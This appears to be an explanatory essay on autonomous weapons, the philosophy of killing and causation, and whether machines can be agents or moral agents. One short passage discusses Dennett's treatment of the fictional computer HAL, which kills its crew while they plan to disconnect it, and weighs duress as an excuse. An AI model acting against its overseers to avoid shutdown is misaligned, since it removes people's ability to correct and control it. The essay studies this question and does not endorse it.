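# Can a Machine Kill a Person? Human Nearness to Lethal Decisions

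## Autonomous weapons and the question they raise

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A soldier switches it on or launches it, and some time later it strikes a radar, a vehicle or a person the soldier has never seen. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, the user "does not choose, or even know" the particular target or the precise time and place of the strike.

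When an autonomous weapon kills someone, people dispute whether the machine killed that person or a human did so using the machine. They also dispute whether the machine decided anything. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025) describes a future in which "a machine, rather than a human, would determine where, when, and against what" force is used. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) maintains that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and to carry out the attack. They differ on this even though both organisations want a treaty that restricts these weapons. A further question is how near a human must have been to the death for the killing to be lawful, or morally acceptable. Nearness here means how closely a person's knowledge, intention, timing and power to stop the attack bear on that particular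 death.

Philosophers and military writers were discussing autonomous weapons by the mid-2000s, but the public campaign dates from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, a coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns called for national moratoria the following month, and in November 117 states agreed to the experts' meeting that opened the Geneva talks in May 2014. The talks have yet to produce a treaty. Government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument in September 2026. In November, the Turkish news outlet Anews reported, a review conference gave them two more years without settling whether the result will be legally binding.

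### From activation to strike

The word "autonomous" suggests a machine with plans of its own. The mechanism is a good deal plainer than that.

A person activates an autonomous weapon by laying it, switching it on or launching it, which roughly determines where it will operate and what sort of thing it will attack. The weapon then searches or waits while its sensors measure the surroundings. The ICRC lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals among the things they may measure. The weapon compares these readings with a target profile, a description of what the sensors must detect before it attacks. If the readings match, the weapon fires or detonates without anyone reviewing the match first.

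Most of what is peculiar about these weapons comes from the target profile, the pattern of sensor data that triggers an attack. A profile might consist of the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, or its speed and direction of travel. Sensors cannot measure whether something is an enemy, so someone has to describe the enemy beforehand in terms of shapes, temperatures and speeds. The weapon will attack whatever fits that description, which can include things the user never meant to hit. In *Target profiles* (2020), Article 36, an organisation that works on weapons policy, proposed using target profiles as the basis for both defining and regulating autonomous weapons.

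A profile can also describe people. An anti-personnel mine has a very crude profile, which is enough pressure on a plate. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to prohibit weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with any others whose target profile represents a person.

Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the ICRC, says that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user. He is referring only to the physical trigger. The user may know the kind of target, the area, and the hours during which the weapon is active, but not which particular object or person will provide the match that sets it off.

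None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC includes technically rudimentary weapons in its definition, and several kinds have been in service for years:

- mines, which the ICRC calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons
- sensor-fused munitions, which detect a target with their own sensors and fire at it
- certain loitering munitions, which are flying bombs that circle over an area until they find something to dive on
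- close-in weapon systems, typically ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles
- active protection systems, which do a similar job for armoured vehicles

Some of these weapons are autonomous only in certain modes. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use such weapons only against objects like missiles, radars and warships, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Armies have used mines much less carefully. The ICRC also sees the range of targets widening, and such weapons have reportedly operated more independently on recent battlefields.

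### Remotely piloted drones and decision support systems

A remotely piloted drone may look exactly like an autonomous weapon to the people underneath it, but its pilot watches a camera picture, picks out a target and fires. The drone isn't autonomous in the relevant sense even if the pilot is thousands of kilometres from the person killed, because the definition doesn't depend on physical distance. An autonomous weapon can go off ten metres from the soldier who switched it on.

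The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous just because it automates functions other than target selection. A drone may fly its own route, and a missile may lock on to a tank the gunner has chosen and follow it round a corner, but in both cases a person selected the target. A missile that flies off to find its own tank does count as autonomous.

A decision support system is software that proposes targets or strikes, which a person then approves or rejects. It might search drone video and intercepted calls and give an officer a list of names or buildings. The ICRC excludes such systems from its definition of autonomous weapons because they are meant to aid a human decision and do not release a weapon themselves. But the same recognition software could be part of either kind of system, depending on whether it is connected to a warhead or a screen.

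### Competing definitions

Many definitions resemble the one at the head of this section. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), for example, counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had the words "human operator". Dropping "human" changed little because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, the new version also defined an operator as a person. One practical difference from the ICRC's approach is that the directive does not apply to mines.

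Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this broad family the "standard view" and contrast it with a "demanding view", which requires the machine to be more sophisticated. Their examples of the demanding view include a 2017 British defence ministry document that reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, Britain could announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood discuss at greater length a proposal by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, who argue that an autonomous weapon must be an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal.

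Lundgren and Wood object that agency, in the sense that matters to ethics and law, includes the ability to take responsibility for one's choices. If the definition required this of a weapon, it would cover only weapons in science fiction. This seems right if "agent" is meant in its full moral sense, though engineers often use the word in a much weaker sense.

Lundgren and Wood also find fault with the standard view. Read literally, it covers trained combat dogs and even human soldiers, since they can select and engage targets without further input. It also excludes broken weapons, because they can't select anything, but a regulator would hardly want a malfunction to exempt a weapon from the rules. Lundgren and Wood fix both problems by referring to "machine-based" weapon systems that select and engage targets "if properly functioning". This definition still covers a huge range of weapons,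 from landmines to anti-radiation missiles to future systems, so they use it only as a base for narrower definitions.

The breadth of the standard definition is useful in disputes about whether a machine can kill or decide, because it leaves open whether a machine acts, chooses or understands anything. Defining the weapon as an agent would assume one side's conclusion.

### In, on and out of the loop

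The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, selecting it and striking it. *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by a person's role in that cycle, and its labels are still used. A person is in the loop if the weapon can strike only when that person commands it. A person is on the loop if the weapon can strike without a command but the person is watching and can override it. People are out of the loop if the weapon selects and strikes targets with no human input and nobody can stop it.

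Official American terms differ slightly. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched a weapon with a human on the loop to what the Department of Defense then called a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". The department treats these as a kind of autonomous weapon, even though a supervisor can stop them. The definition used here likewise counts a weapon as autonomous if it can go through the steps without anyone intervening, whether or not a person can interrupt them.

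The line between a person being "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is blurry. A commander can turn on a sentry gun that will fire at any moving object within a certain area, and can also turn it off. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, still classes the gun as out-of-the-loop, along with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, because a human can't monitor and react at anything like the machine's speed. The entry treats the distinction as one of degree. Human Rights Watch took a similar view in 2012, counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but the supervision was too limited to matter.

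Military planners use the same vocabulary. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a 2026 Bloomberg report, revised American targeting doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a human initiates actions. The doctrine also envisions later systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

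### Four invented cases

Definitions like these are easier to agree to than to apply, so it helps to test them on specific deaths. The four cases below are invented.

1. The rifle shot. A soldier sees an enemy soldier across a field, aims at him and fires. The enemy soldier dies.
2. The mine. An army engineer buries an anti-personnel mine beside a path. A year later somebody steps on it and dies.
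3. The loitering munition. At 10:00 a crew launches a loitering munition to search 20 square kilometres for armed pick-up trucks. At 10:40 it detects one that nobody had seen, dives on it and kills the driver.
4. The approved strike. Software proposes a strike on a named man. An officer looks at the proposal for 30 seconds and approves it, and the strike kills him.

The loitering munition is an autonomous weapon under every version of the standard view. The ICRC counts the mine as one too, but the US Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. The rifle is clearly not an autonomous weapon. The software in the approved strike is a decision support system, however one judges the 30-second approval.

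The loop labels put the rifleman and the officer in the same group. Both are in the loop because neither death happens without a specific human command, even though the rifleman was looking at a man and the officer at a proposal on a screen. Nobody is in the loop when the mine goes off. The loitering munition's crew are out of the loop if they have no live picture and no means of calling the munition back. If they have a video link and an abort button that they have time to use, they are on the loop, although the munition, the truck and the match are the same in both cases.

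The time between the last human act and the death also varies, from a moment for the rifle to 40 minutes for the loitering munition and a year for the mine. A longer gap does not always mean that the people involved knew less. The rifleman could see his victim but presumably did not know his name. The officer knew the man's name but may never have seen him. The crew of the loitering munition knew what kind of vehicle they were after and that it would be somewhere within an area of about 20 square kilometres, but they had no particular truck or driver in mind. The engineer who laid the mine knew exactly where any death would occur, but not who would die or when.

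## Causing a death and killing someone

People say that an avalanche killed a skier or a bomb killed six people without implying that either meant to. In this sense, killing a person only requires causing their death, so a mine or a loitering munition can clearly do it. People who deny that machines kill must mean something more by the word.

The subject of "kill" can be a cause, an instrument or an agent. A cause is whatever brings the death about, like the avalanche. An instrument is a cause that somebody uses for a purpose, like the bullet in the rifle shot. An agent performs the killing as an action, as the rifleman does. The word "with" helps to distinguish instruments from other causes. The rifleman kills with a bullet, but a person kills a skier with an avalanche only if they set it off on purpose. The avalanche is then an instrument even though the snow behaves the same way as in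 a natural avalanche, so whether a thing is an instrument depends on what a person did with it.

Speakers can also name either a thing or an event as the cause of the same effect. Baron-Schmitt points out in *Thing Causation* that when a bomb explodes and a building collapses, we can attribute the collapse to either the explosion or the bomb, and that this pairing is systematic. "The munition killed the driver" and "the explosion killed the driver" can report the same death, and neither sentence implies that the munition had a purpose of its own.

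### Two deaths in factories

In January 1979 Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts. The arm of an automated retrieval machine hit him from behind and killed him. In July 1981 Kenji Urada, who worked at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, went to service a robot without shutting it down completely. Its arm pushed him into a neighbouring machine, and he died. Histories of robotics regularly list the two men among the first people killed by robots.

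That description is true, and nothing in either factory selected a person to kill. The machine at Flat Rock was moving castings and had no target profile for Williams to match. Ford used it as an instrument for fetching parts, but it was only a cause of Williams's death. Even a mine is more closely connected to its victim, since someone designed it to explode when a person steps on it.

"Machines already kill people" is a fair description of 1979, but it doesn't support the claim that a machine can be a killer in the way a soldier can. "Machines never kill, only people do" is the opposite mistake if it is meant as a claim about how English speakers use the word "kill".

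### Why killing is not simply causing to die

The obvious way to get from the thin sense to the fuller one is to define killing as causing someone to die, and then to ask what kind of causing it is. Some linguists in the 1960s went further and derived the verb "kill" from an underlying "cause to die". The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied in *Three Reasons for Not Deriving "Kill" from "Cause to Die"* (1970). The linguist Harley (2004), in *Fodor & decomposition*, sets out his evidence, which consists of pairs of sentences that ought to behave alike if the derivation were right:

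- "John caused Mary to die, and it surprised me that she did so" makes sense, because "did so" refers to her dying. "John killed Mary, and it surprised me that she did so" does not.
- "Floyd caused the glass to melt on Sunday by heating it on Saturday" is fine. "Floyd melted the glass on Sunday by heating it on Saturday" is not. Fodor's point covers "kill" too.
- In "John caused Bill to die by swallowing his tongue", Bill can be the one who swallowed it. In "John killed Bill by swallowing his tongue", it has to be John.

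Harley thinks grammar can explain most of this. "John killed Bill" has only one tense, so it allows only one date, and the "by" phrase has only one subject to attach to. The verb's meaning could still include both a causing and a dying. She accepts Fodor's "did so" examples for "kill", but not for "melt". His evidence therefore counts against a particular derivation, but it can't show by itself that killing is something more than causing a death.

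Invented cases are better examples. Jerrold Katz, another philosopher of language, described a gunsmith who botches the repair of a sheriff's revolver. Two days later the revolver jams in a gunfight, and an outlaw shoots the sheriff dead. The gunsmith's work helped to cause the death, but Katz held that it is false to say the gunsmith killed the sheriff.

Martin (2018), in *Time in probabilistic causation*, is less strict. People do say things like "NHS supplies chaos killed my brother", and "at the end of the day, the gunsmith ended up killing the sheriff" sounds a good deal better than Katz's flat statement. She argues that listeners normally infer a direct connection from "kill", but that directness is not part of the word's meaning. Her account of directness starts from a condition that she takes from the philosopher Igal Kvart:

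P(O | C, W) > P(O | not-C, W)

Here C is the earlier event, O is the outcome, and W is the history of the world up to C. The condition holds when C makes O more likely, judged from the moment C happens. Shooting a sheriff satisfies the condition, but repairing his gun does not, because nobody yet knows that the repair is faulty and the gunsmith's part in the death becomes clear only in hindsight. Martin thinks that without some special context, speakers use "kill" only when the earlier event was already sufficient for the death, judged from the moment it happened.

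Burying the mine beside a path clearly raises the chance that somebody will die there, but hardly raises the chance that the victim will be this particular person, who may not have heard of the path when the mine was buried. Similarly, launching the loitering munition raises the chance that some driver of an armed pick-up will die within 20 square kilometres much more than it raises the chance that this particular driver will.

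Martin also noticed that when a death comes long after the event that caused it, the event makes a more natural subject for "killed" than the person does. Suppose Fred accidentally shoots his dog on 23 December. Her English informants accepted "this gunshot eventually killed him on December 25" but balked at "he eventually killed him on December 25". If the pattern extends from gunshots to mines, it would help explain why "a mine killed her" sounds natural a year after the engineer buried it. The sentence would then leave out the engineer because of the delay, and his absence would not be evidence that the mine has taken over his role.

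Others think the difference between killing and causing to die is more than a matter of usage. Byrne argues in *MAKING Metaphysics* that killing, like breaking and flooding, is a relation of its own that can't be reduced to causation. In one of his cases, Annie beats Ben and leaves him unable to move, and a freak bolt of lightning stops his heart. Annie's attack is part of why he died, but she didn't kill him. If he had died of exposure overnight instead, she would have killed him.

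In another case, Annie poisons Ben the day before his cruise. He goes to hospital and misses the ship, which sinks with everyone aboard, and the poison kills him a week later. Annie has surely killed Ben, but Byrne finds it much less clear that she caused him to die, because he lived longer than he would have if she had not poisoned him.

Byrne gives verdicts on cases but no theory of what killing is, and not everyone will accept all of his verdicts. For instance, he denies that a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley onto one man to save five has killed the man. Another case involves a crude autonomous machine, a self-driving trolley that has malfunctioned and now runs down the nearest person on connected track. Bloggs jumps clear, so the trolley turns down a spur and runs down another man. Byrne writes that the trolley kills this second man and that Bloggs does not. This verdict requires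 only the thin sense of "kill", and Byrne never suggests that going for the nearest person makes the trolley an agent.

### The time of a killing

The delay between act and death creates a puzzle even when no machine is involved. Judith Jarvis Thomson raised it in *The Time of a Killing* (1971) as a difficulty for the view that someone who kills by shooting performs a single action. Bennett (1973), in *Shooting, Killing, and Dying*, replies to her with the example of a duel. A shoots B at dawn, and B dies of the wound at dusk. At noon B is alive, so A has shot him but has not killed him. The shooting and the killing therefore seem to be two different acts. But it is hard to say what the second act was, because A could have died at dawn with B's bullet in his heart and done nothing after that.

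Suppose A acts at dawn and B dies as a result at dusk. Thomson held that no short answer to "when did A kill B?" is satisfactory, because "at dawn" suggests that B died at dawn and "at dusk" suggests that A did something at dusk. Bennett agrees, but he thinks a longer answer is available, namely that A performed one action, at dawn, and it became a killing at dusk.

Thomson had called this idea fanciful, but Bennett defends it by pointing out that actions often acquire new descriptions after they are over. In 1813 a woman gave birth to the composer of *Parsifal*, though nobody could have said so until Richard Wagner composed it about 1880. Prosecutors do something similar when they charge a man with assault and change the charge to homicide after his victim dies. Bennett's answer sounds odd, but it accounts for everything that happened without adding a second action by the attacker, who may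 be dead by the time his victim dies.

On Bennett's view, burying the mine became a killing a year after the engineer did it, whether or not he was still alive. The launch of the loitering munition at 10:00 became a killing at 10:40. For those 40 minutes, the crew had done everything they needed to do but had not yet killed anyone. If they had an abort button, they could still have prevented the launch from becoming a killing, which the rifleman could not do once he had fired.

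### The accordion effect

Bennett's solution treats the shooting and the killing as one action under two descriptions. Joel Feinberg had already named this way of talking the accordion effect in an essay first published in 1965. Fockner (2013) retells his example in *What is the accordion effect?*. Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter's opening the door caused the death, that his startling Paul caused it, or that Peter killed Paul. The description stretches to include more of the consequences or shrinks to leave them out. We can also say that the rifleman moved a finger, pulled a trigger, fired a rifle or killed a man.

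Donald Davidson took this further in *Agency* (1971), where he wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He argued that the rifleman performed one action, moving his finger, rather than four, and that the longer descriptions identify that movement by its effects.

Davidson also proposed testing whether someone is the agent of an event by asking whether what the person did was intentional under at least one description. An officer torpedoes a ship that he believes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is his action, although he did not intend it under that description. If a wave had thrown him against the firing button, he would not have been the agent.

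Under Davidson's test, the munition's crew killed the driver. They had never heard of him, but they intentionally launched a weapon at whatever armed pick-up it might find, and that launch can also be described as killing him. The engineer also killed the person on the path by burying the mine. The crew and the engineer had far less information about their victims than the officer had about his ship, but that makes no difference under the test.

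Davidson's test for agency is very generous. He says that if the officer had pressed the button believing it would summon a steward with a cup of tea, he would still have sunk the *Bismarck*. A person can therefore be the agent of a killing in Davidson's sense and be blameless, so his account can't be used to decide who should answer for a death.

Davidson attributes effects to objects much less readily than to people. If Jones swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, then Jones broke the window, but we don't say that the bat did. We do say that the ball broke it, which Davidson takes as shorthand for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. He would presumably also treat "the munition killed the driver" as shorthand, unless the munition did something intentionally. Whether a machine could do something intentionally is a question for theories of machine agency.

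Feinberg's accordion has a narrower range than Davidson's. Michael Bratman compared the two in 2006 and noted that Feinberg needs a suitable verb for the effect, which often doesn't exist when other people come in between. Causing someone to move his finger is not the same as moving his finger. Fockner explains the restriction by Feinberg's purpose, which was to expose the causal claim in sentences like "Peter killed Paul". For Feinberg, calling a low-pressure system responsible for bad weather means only that it caused the weather. A mine is "responsible" for a death in the same sense.

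Even Davidson hesitates when a second person acts. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones certainly didn't shoot Clifford, and Davidson says that we may or may not want to say that Jones killed him. Byrne thinks that "Godfather killed Victim", said of a man who ordered a henchman to do it, is a figure of speech meaning that Godfather had Victim killed. If an autonomous weapon's selection of the truck were like Smith's decision to shoot, the accordion effect might not extend from the launch to the driver's death, and so the crew might not have killed the driver.

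### Intervening acts and innocent agents

In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the legal rule for when a second person's later act relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. It normally does so if the second person acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts, intends to exploit the situation the first person created, and is not acting in concert with the first person. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation.

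The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult chooses to take the drug. *The Doctrine of Causation* reports that the Court of Appeal later applied *Kennedy* to a defendant who had given whisky to a man, who drank it and died. The court found that the chain of causation was unbroken. The victim did not know that the defendant wanted him dead, so his choice to drink the whisky was not informed.

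Courts can disagree about how to apply the rule. In the English case *R v Wallace*, a woman threw sulphuric acid over Mark van Dongen and left him paralysed and in unbearable pain. Belgian doctors, acting lawfully and at his request, gave him a fatal injection. The trial judge held that his request and the doctors' act were free and voluntary, and so broke the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2018 that a jury could find otherwise, and a second jury then acquitted her of murder. The doctors acted deliberately, but they were also responding to the injuries she had caused.

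Courts do not always ask whether the later act was free. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 2 Interactive key cases* describes a company that kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap. A stranger opened the tap, and the diesel ran into a river. The House of Lords asked whether the stranger's act was normal or extraordinary, and judged it normal. In *Kennedy* the Lords approved that decision but confined it to the pollution statute.

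A separate doctrine, innocent agency, covers people whose acts are not free or informed enough to break the chain of causation. Someone who commits a crime through a young child or a deceived adult is legally treated as having committed it personally. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave laudanum to the baby's nurse and told her it was medicine. The nurse saw no need for it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece, where her small son found it and gave some to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder. Neither the nurse nor the boy had broken the chain of causation, even though the boy acted on his own initiative.

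### What a machine's target selection resembles

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the munition's selection of the truck does not displace the crew. Matching a target profile is not the same as knowing what a truck or a driver is, and the munition was not exploiting the launch for a purpose of its own. But if a hacker had taken control at 10:20 and steered the munition into a bus, the hacker, not the crew, would have killed the passengers, because the hacker's act would have been free, deliberate and informed.

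The resemblance to an innocent agent is closer. The crew could have told a gullible recruit that every armed pick-up in the area was an empty practice target and sent him out to shoot at any he found. The recruit would find and select the truck, then fire, but the law would still treat the crew as the killers if they knew someone was inside. So selecting the target is not enough to make someone the killer in law, even when a human does the selecting.

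But the recruit might notice a face behind the windscreen and hold his fire, just as the nurse left the laudanum on the mantelpiece. The munition can withhold an attack only if its designers built it to do so when it detects certain things. Lawyers also don't need the doctrine of innocent agency to connect the crew with the death. The doctrine applies to human intermediaries, whose movements would otherwise count as their own acts, and isn't needed when the intermediary is a rifle.

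A man who pushes a boulder off a cliff onto a busy road kills whoever is underneath, and the boulder plainly doesn't come between him and the death. The boulder falls the same way whether the road is full or empty, while the munition dives only if it detects something that fits its target profile. This sensitivity to the target makes "selection" a natural word for what the munition does. But the mine is also sensitive in a very crude way, since it does nothing until somebody treads on it, and nobody thinks this puts the mine between the engineer and the victim.

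The only person who could count as intervening is the victim, who trod on the mine. Byrne reports the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby's proposal that a person kills someone by causing the death when no other human being causes it more immediately. Read strictly, her rule would clear the engineer, since the victim was the nearest human cause. Byrne objects that if Annie puts peroxide in Ben's pomade and Ben unknowingly rubs it in, Annie still turns his hair white. Hart and Honoré avoid the problem because the victim did not know about the mine. The question the Lords asked about the diesel tap would lead to the same answer, because walking along a path is a normal act.

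A malfunction is harder to classify, although it doesn't make the munition an agent. Suppose a fault makes the munition dive on an ambulance. If the fault was as freakish as the lightning that struck Ben, the crew may have caused the deaths without killing anyone. If such faults are an ordinary hazard of the weapon, the case looks more like the death from exposure, and the crew killed the people in the ambulance.

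On the accounts of Davidson, Bennett, and Hart and Honoré, when both weapons work as designed, the engineer killed with a mine and the crew killed with a loitering munition. The mine and the munition also killed, in the thin sense. Anyone who claims that the munition killed in a fuller sense has to explain what it has that a mine lacks. More sensors and a longer target profile give it a finer sensitivity of the same kind. A machine could be the killer in place of its users only if something made the selection the machine's own act, and the dispute is about whether any machine meets that condition.

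## Whether a machine can be the one who kills

Diving on the truck could be the munition's own act only if the munition were an agent of some kind. Some philosophers define "agent" more strictly than others, and some of the disagreement about killer robots comes from people applying different definitions.

The least demanding standard is goal-directed behaviour. A system meets it if it adjusts what it does to bring about a result, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Intentional action also requires the system to act because of what it believes and what it wants or intends. A dog digging under a fence to get at a rabbit plausibly qualifies. Moral agency also requires the capacities that make blame appropriate, such as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Most adults have these capacities, but dogs and toddlers don't.

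In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) uses Johannes Himmelreich's term "minimal agents" for anything that acts intentionally without being a moral agent. His standard examples are animals and children. If a machine were a minimal agent, it could act without being answerable for what it did.

The phrase "killer robot" blurs these standards. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, complain that it suggests a robot that intends to kill and is perhaps even conscious, whereas nobody calls a missile that kills someone a "killer missile". They contrast killer robots with "killing robots", which presumably need only be machines that kill.

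### Acting on beliefs and intentions

Dennett (1997), in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?*, starts from a newspaper cutting about Kenji Urada's death at the Kawasaki plant and asks what a machine would need before such a death could be murder. HAL is the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The essay appeared again in 2020 under the title *Did HAL Commit Murder?*

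Murder requires *mens rea*, the legal term for a guilty mind. Dennett points out that this has nothing to do with feelings, since a cold-blooded murderer is no less guilty for being cold-blooded. Purposes and beliefs are enough, and he thinks many computer programs already have simple versions of both. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Its designers could not have found the winning moves themselves. Dennett concludes that Deep Blue beat Kasparov, rather than its designers doing so, just as Kasparov, rather than his chess teachers, went on to win the match.

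This verdict is based on Dennett's theory of the "intentional stance", which List (2021) sets out as a test in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. To take this stance is to treat something as if it had beliefs and desires and predict its behaviour on that basis. If this yields enough sufficiently good predictions, the thing is an intentional system, and nothing further has to be going on inside it. A volcano fails the test because physics predicts its behaviour better than any guess about what it wants.

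A mine does badly on this test too. Supposing that it wants to explode lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from knowing about the pressure plate. The loitering munition does better. An observer who knew nothing about its software could predict much of its flight by supposing that it wants to hit an armed pick-up and believes there isn't one on this road. The more varied its behaviour, the better it does. If it only flies up and down in straight lines until something matches, supposing that it has beliefs and desires helps very little in predicting what it will do.

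List defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are, has states encoding how it would like things to be, and can act to bring its surroundings closer to what it would like. Köhler applies a similar definition to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program has states that track the position on the board and a state that functions as the aim of winning, and it chooses moves accordingly.

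This argument assumes functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. For example, seeing beer in the fridge typically produces a state that, combined with a desire for beer, sends its owner to the fridge. On this theory, that state is the belief that there is beer in the fridge, whether it is in a brain or a computer. Köhler stresses that these conditions are easy to meet, which could count for or against the theory.

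List also offers an argument that relies less on any particular theory of the mind. It starts from corporations:

1. We can't make sense of how certain organised groups behave without treating them as intentional agents. Economists explain firms as pursuing profit, and theorists of international relations explain the Cold War as a contest between two strategic players.
2. If we can't explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
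3. So we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups really are intentional agents.

List thinks the same is true of many artificial systems. The argument doesn't imply that every group is an agent, since treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent explains nothing. It doesn't clearly imply that the munition is an agent either. Its engineers can explain the dive by citing the sensor reading, the target profile and the guidance software, so talking about what the munition wanted is convenient for them but hardly necessary. They might find such talk much harder to avoid if the weapon ran on a large learned network whose workings they could not follow. List allows that some of the more limited systems may be "advanced tools" and not agents.

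A common objection is that a program only carries out decisions its programmers have already made. Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, replies that the programmers of a chess program can't determine which move it will make, and would lose to a grandmaster whom the program could beat. The software does fix every move, but if determinism is true, the laws of nature also fix everything people do, and Misselhorn does not think people would then stop being agents.

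Her reply shows that the programmers didn't choose the moves, but not that the program is an agent. A pocket calculator is better at long division than the engineer who designed it, and few people would call it an agent. Misselhorn's standard for agency is lower than List's. She ranks agents by their intelligence and by how well they operate without outside intervention, and she counts the chess program as an agent because its behaviour is goal-directed and suited to its goal. She also denies that such systems have intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things. She and List both call computers agents, but List makes a claim about beliefs and desires that she rejects.

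### Johnson's missing condition

The philosopher Deborah Johnson accepts that computers cause harm in much the way people do, but denies that they act. In *Computer Systems* (2006), Johnson sets out five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has internal mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
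3. The internal states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson grants that computers meet the last four conditions. They fail the first because they have no mental states and, more importantly, because they never intend to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her and Jack doesn't, because only John formed an intention to. Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious.

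We would expect the munition to do the same thing whenever it had identical sensor readings and settings. Someone could build in a random element so that it only sometimes dived, but Johnson would not count this as freedom. She says we have no way of knowing whether unpredictability in a computer resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally.

This is a reasonable ground for doubt, but Johnson concludes that computers "can never be" independent moral agents. If we can't know whether a machine's freedom is like ours, we can't rule out that it is. Her account also depends on a view of freedom that many philosophers reject. They think a person can act freely even if their beliefs and desires fully determine what they do. On their view, either John and Jack differed in some belief or desire after all, or it was chance that one of them fired.

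If the munition ran on a language model, it could also transmit a statement about its own intentions, such as "I intend to strike the grey truck", before diving. A functionalist would ask whether the same internal state produced the sentence and steered the dive. If the sentence was generated separately, it would be no better evidence of an intention than a label painted on the casing. Dennett makes a similar point about HAL's "I'm afraid", which might be a stock phrase inserted by programmers or might reflect internal states that shift HAL's attention and priorities as fear does in people. Johnson's objection would remain in either case, because a fluent report of an intention is not evidence of freedom.

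### What moral agency adds

Dennett readily attributes beliefs and desires to machines but is much more reluctant to attribute responsibility to them. He says that cheating was literally unthinkable for Deep Blue, so nothing it could do on a chessboard would deserve blame. To be morally responsible, a machine would need beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires, which he calls higher-order intentionality. It would also need to know enough about human life to understand what it was doing to people, and to be open to persuasion by reasons and new evidence.

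HAL seems to meet these conditions, and Dennett treats it as a defendant who might have an excuse. He considers whether HAL had gone insane, whether its training amounted to brainwashing, and whether it acted under duress, since the crew were planning to disconnect it. He would defend HAL partly by arguing that it may not have known disconnection was reversible. Something that could not be guilty would not need these excuses, so for Dennett a machine could in principle commit murder.

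In 1997 Deep Blue was clearly different from HAL because it could not discuss or criticise its own play. Systems built on language models can now do something that at least looks like this, so an observer can no longer rule out higher-order intentionality just because a machine can't talk about its own reasoning. But Dennett made higher-order intentionality a necessary condition of responsibility, so a machine that had it could still lack responsibility. A munition that only compares sensor readings with a target profile is far from meeting even this condition.

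By contrast, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, drop mental states, free will and responsibility from the requirements for moral agency. Under their guidelines, a system is an agent if it can respond to a stimulus, change its state without one, and change the rules by which its state changes. They then set a moral threshold for what the system does. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

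The mine only responds to stimuli. The munition can also change its state without a stimulus, for instance by following a timed search pattern, but it can change its rules only if it learns during flight. Whether it seems to change its rules depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer considers. A soldier watching the munition might think its rules had changed, while an engineer with access to the software could see that it had followed one fixed program.

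*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* argues that if a system's designer can see that a fixed table of rules controls it, the system is not a moral agent and the designer bears full responsibility for what it does.

Floridi and Sanders also use "evil" in a weak sense. If the threshold is "never hit an ambulance" and a munition that qualifies as an agent hits one, they would call the munition evil but wouldn't blame it, so the word means little more than "in breach of a standard". This sense could be useful to someone inspecting weapons, but it can't settle whether the munition is a killer in the sense that a murderer is.

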